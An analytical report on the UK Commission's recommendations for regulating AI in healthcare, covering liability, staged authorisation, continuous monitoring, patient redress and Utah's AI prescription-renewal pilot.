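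The lawyers and regulators explained how this could happen. A developer updates its model, or the model's performance drifts as the hospital's patients change. The hospital is under pressure to keep using the model. The contract describes the product as "decision support", which implies that the doctor makes the decision. The doctor may not know about the update or have figures on recent performance, but must still judge whether to rely on the output. If the patient comes to harm, the claim falls on the doctor and the NHS, while the companies further up the supply chain may pay nothing.

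Participants also pointed out that patients may not know AI influenced their care, and that complex systems make it hard to prove what caused a harm. This supports the part of the claim about patients being unable to challenge decisions, but it is expert judgement rather than a count of cases, which would be difficult to produce. A review for the Commission of work on classifying AI harms in healthcare included 16 studies and found little evidence from real use.

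The companies at techUK preferred clearer guidance to new liability laws, as one would expect, since new laws might make them liable. They also made the useful suggestion of building logs into AI products, connecting incident reporting to patients' electronic records, and tracking signals such as how often clinicians rely on the software. A safety team could use those signals to look for automation bias. But a patient's lawyer could also use them against an overworked doctor, so hospitals would need to record workloads too.

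Separate discussions with 117 people from 31 professional and healthcare organisations raised two problems that better logs would not solve. Junior staff may be afraid to question a tool that their hospital has endorsed. And when one part of the health service adopts AI, other parts may not be able to tell, so a GP who receives a hospital letter could act on an AI-influenced decision without knowing it.

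### What the recommendations would change

The Commission grouped its 44 recommendations into regulation of products throughout their use, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes many of them. The table compares seven main proposals with the claim about unclear records. Its costs are estimates based on who would do the work.

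| Proposal | Part of the claim it addresses | Who would probably pay | What the patient's record could still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | Errors go uncorrected | Developers and the first hospitals to use a model | That the software was still on trial |
| Continuous monitoring | Reviewers can't reconstruct decisions; errors go uncorrected | Developers, and hospitals that supply data | What the AI found in this patient's case |
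| Public safety information | Trust does not match performance | The MHRA, and developers that report to it | Which product and version the hospital used |
| An expectation to be informed | Patients can't challenge decisions | Hospitals and GP practices | How the AI's output affected the decision |
| Shared responsibility | Errors go uncorrected | Developers and hospitals | Who was responsible for each step |
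| Access to redress | Patients can't challenge decisions | The NHS, and possibly developers | Evidence that AI contributed to the harm |
| Stronger enforcement | Errors go uncorrected | The MHRA, and manufacturers that break the rules | The clinician's reasons |

As the MHRA and HTN describe them, none of these seven proposals covers what clinicians should write in the chart. They mostly concern the systemic and compliance layers of oversight, where poor records probably do the most damage. A regulator could therefore achieve a good deal through them even if charts stayed as they are, though individual patients would gain less.

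Of the Commission's proposals, continuous monitoring is the most likely to catch a fault like the one that tripled a mammography tool's recall flags after a software upgrade. Manufacturers would report more regularly on how their devices perform, and would have a clear way to report declining performance and new risks. The Commission also wants the MHRA to let developers get certain kinds of update approved in advance. Developers could then fix weaknesses sooner, but the software might change more often. That would make it more important to keep a version history, which British rules on medical radiation don't require.

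Hospitals would have to do some of the monitoring, which could be expensive. If a hospital used 20 AI tools and a clinician checked 100 outputs from each every quarter, at five minutes per output, the checks would take about 167 hours, or roughly 40% of one full-time clinician's working time. A large teaching hospital can afford this, but a small one might do it badly or not at all. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, told the MHRA that the "real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

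The proposed public search tool would let anyone look up safety information about a specific AI device, including reported incidents. The Commission modelled it on the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which list suspected side effects reported for each medicine. Such lists are hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the product. For example, ten reports about software that has analysed a million scans may be less worrying than two about software that has analysed a thousand.

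An empty list would be worse, because a patient might take it as proof of safety. The Commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, which has received very few reports about AI scribes. The search tool would not be informative until that happens. Even then, most scribes might not appear in it, because it would cover only medical devices and simple scribes don't count as devices.

The Commission also proposes a clearer definition of a medical device. It found that many AI products enter the market as Class I (lowest-risk) devices on the manufacturer's own declaration. Some of them may need an outside check before they go on sale.

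An "expectation to be informed" is weaker than a right. Under it, hospitals would normally be expected to tell patients when AI plays a part in their care, in a way that is proportionate to the use. This proportionality could prevent too many notices, but a hospital could also use it to decide that a poster in the waiting room is enough. The expectation would help patients much more if it applied to the report or letter they receive afterwards.

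Shared responsibility would respond to the worry about liability sinks. Manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators would each have defined duties, and purchase contracts would set out the risk controls that the developer and the hospital had agreed to. The Commission hopes this will keep staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A contract can require a developer to announce each update, but the patient is not a party to it and may never see it. A complaint could therefore pass between the hospital and the developer, each pointing to the other's duties. Naming one office that must answer the patient would avoid this.

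The proposal on redress is the least developed. The Department of Health and Social Care would convene healthcare organisations to ensure that patients can get redress when their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". This standard resembles the existing test for negligence, so it might not help a patient whose doctor reasonably relied on a wrong AI output. A no-fault scheme could compensate such patients, but it would need funding, and the patient would still need evidence that AI had contributed to the harm.

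Fining manufacturers that break the law would help enforce the other rules, but it would not address hospitals that delete their logs too early or radiologists who never explain why they rejected a flag.

### How a learner's licence for software would work

The MHRA compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. A developer would first get permission to use a new model under close supervision and within tight limits. Hospitals would collect evidence on how it performed with real patients, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation if the evidence was good enough. HTN reports that the first users could be healthcare providers that can demonstrate "AI readiness", meaning they have the governance and risk controls to use the model safely. In March 2026 the commissioners considered a plan to accredit such providers, according to the MHRA's *Summary Minutes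 Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026).

The case for staged approval is strong. If three or four hospitals had first used the Epic sepsis model under supervision and published their results, other hospitals could have learned of its failings before they started using it.

They might also have been unlucky in their choice of hospitals. The sepsis model's accuracy varied so much between sites that it could have passed at one hospital and failed at another. Choosing only well-prepared hospitals makes this worse, because they tend to have more specialists, better data and more time to check results. A tool that is fully licensed after a trial at a teaching hospital may not work at a small hospital with two radiologists. The MHRA could address this by requiring each trial to include at least one ordinary hospital, with extra staff there for supervision.

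The choice of hospitals also affects fairness. Patients near an accredited hospital would get promising tools first, and would also be the first to experience their faults. This might be the two-tier service that carers in the National Voices groups had warned about.

The first stage should last longer when mistakes take longer to discover. One year could be long enough for software that detects brain bleeds but far too short for breast screening software, unless the developer could also test it on old mammograms with known outcomes. A longer first stage would not help much with an AI scribe unless someone compared its notes with recordings.

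Automation bias could also weaken the supervision, because a doctor who watches the software carefully for a week may then begin to trust it. The trial would produce better evidence if clinicians recorded their own opinion on a random share of cases before seeing the AI's output. This would measure the software and the supervision separately, and it would take up clinicians' time only for a limited period.

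L-plates also warn other road users. A hospital could similarly tell patients that a tool has only provisional authorisation and note this in their charts. A doctor reading the record a year later would know to treat the result with some caution, and if the tool failed its trial, the hospital could quickly find the patients who might need another test.

It is unclear whether those patients would be taking part in research. A hospital that collects evidence on an unproven model is doing something much like a study, even if the MHRA calls the arrangement a licence. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, asked the Commission for more clarity on when AI-related activities count as research (*HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). Whether an activity counts as research affects what patients must be told and whether they can refuse.

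### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried a staged approach with an AI system that makes a decision usually left to doctors. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people already taking a medicine. Patients go online, where the system checks their prescription history and asks the kind of questions a doctor would ask. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The pilot covered about 190 common medicines at launch and excluded riskier ones, such as controlled painkillers. A state office that oversees AI can relax some rules for companies while it supervises them.

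Under the plan announced at launch, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The AI could then issue renewals in that class without a doctor approving each one beforehand. Counting by class is sensible because software that handles cholesterol drugs well might handle antidepressants badly.

But a review of 250 renewals can easily miss rare mistakes. If doctors checked 250 renewals and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, the first 250 would have a 78% chance of containing none. The review can catch plainly unfit software, but someone has to keep checking samples for as long as the AI is in use and follow up on what happens to the patients.

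Before the launch, Doctronic said its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is encouraging, but urgent care differs from prescription renewals, and doctors can also be wrong. The state would learn more from counts of harmful interactions, hospital admissions, renewals that a pharmacist questioned, and patients the AI referred to a doctor. A very low referral rate could mean that the AI was too confident, while a very high rate could mean that it was saving little work.

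The American Medical Association's chief executive warned that AI prescribing without input from doctors poses serious risks. When renewing a prescription, a doctor may notice that a patient's blood pressure has dropped and the dose is now too high. But patients who wait days for a routine renewal may miss doses, which can also harm them. A fair evaluation would count both kinds of harm.

People who use Utah's pilot know that AI is involved because they have chosen an AI service. In a British version, patients whose scans go through provisionally authorised software would not make that choice, so they may not know. Utah's AI also renews prescriptions itself, so the prescription record can identify the software as the source. When software only advises a radiologist, its part in the decision is much harder to trace.

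### Objections and the government's response

Companies mostly objected to cost and delay. According to the MHRA's (2026) summary of the call for evidence, one industry organisation said that "excessively burdensome frameworks" could hold back technologies that would help patients, and another wanted a risk-based approach to keep down the cost of compliance. Staged authorisation partly addresses this objection, because developers could reach patients sooner. But they would have the extra work of collecting evidence during the first stage and monitoring the product afterwards. A small company might find that harder than a single approval, even a slow one, because it would have to pay for monitoring for as long as it sold the product.

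Industry seems to have felt heard. In June, techUK said its members' priorities were well represented in the evidence. The medical technology association ABHI, which had contributed to one of the working groups, welcomed the final report's focus on proportionate and predictable rules.

Clinicians were more divided. One respondent to the call for evidence thought the route into the NHS "too restrictive" for tools that already had good evidence. Others worried about losing skills, relying too much on AI, and having to oversee it without clear instructions on when to challenge it. The Royal College of Radiologists was particularly pleased with the support for monitoring AI tools once they are in use. Its members would have to do much of that work, so their support may depend on whether hospitals give them time for it.

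Patients and charities wanted more control than the main proposals offer. Participants in the National Voices groups wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out where needed. An expectation that patients will be informed does not give them those choices. Some charities also wanted responsibility for harm to reflect the roles of everyone involved. That would be fairer to clinicians, but an injured patient could have to pursue more organisations.

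The MHRA's announcement includes only favourable reactions, as expected in a press release, so it is a poor guide to how much opposition remains. One supporter, the chief executive of Newton's Tree, said that AI performance can change once a system is in routine use. His company monitors AI for the NHS, so he has seen this happen, but he also stands to gain from a rule that requires monitoring.

*Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, offers a broader defence of the recommendations. It argues that a country doesn't have to choose between regulation and innovation, and that much of the hoped-for innovation can't happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate and evaluate AI. Hospitals can adopt a tool widely without good evaluation, as many did with the sepsis model, but this isn't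 the innovation people hoped for.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, less than four weeks after the report came out. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out first priorities and next steps for each. The government said its acceptance committed the UK to a "world-leading agile approach" to regulating AI devices (Bone, 2026, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*).

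The accepted recommendations still have to be put into practice. Some of the 44 require little more than a meeting or a toolkit, so the government could fulfil them without changing what happens to any patient. Continuous monitoring and staged authorisation need rules, staff and money. The first practical step is a new round of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing AI devices under supervision. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that this round will focus on monitoring devices after sale and managing them safely throughout their use. It would be a good opportunity to test whether an investigator can start from one patient's chart and find out which version of the software ran, what it produced and what the clinician did with the output.
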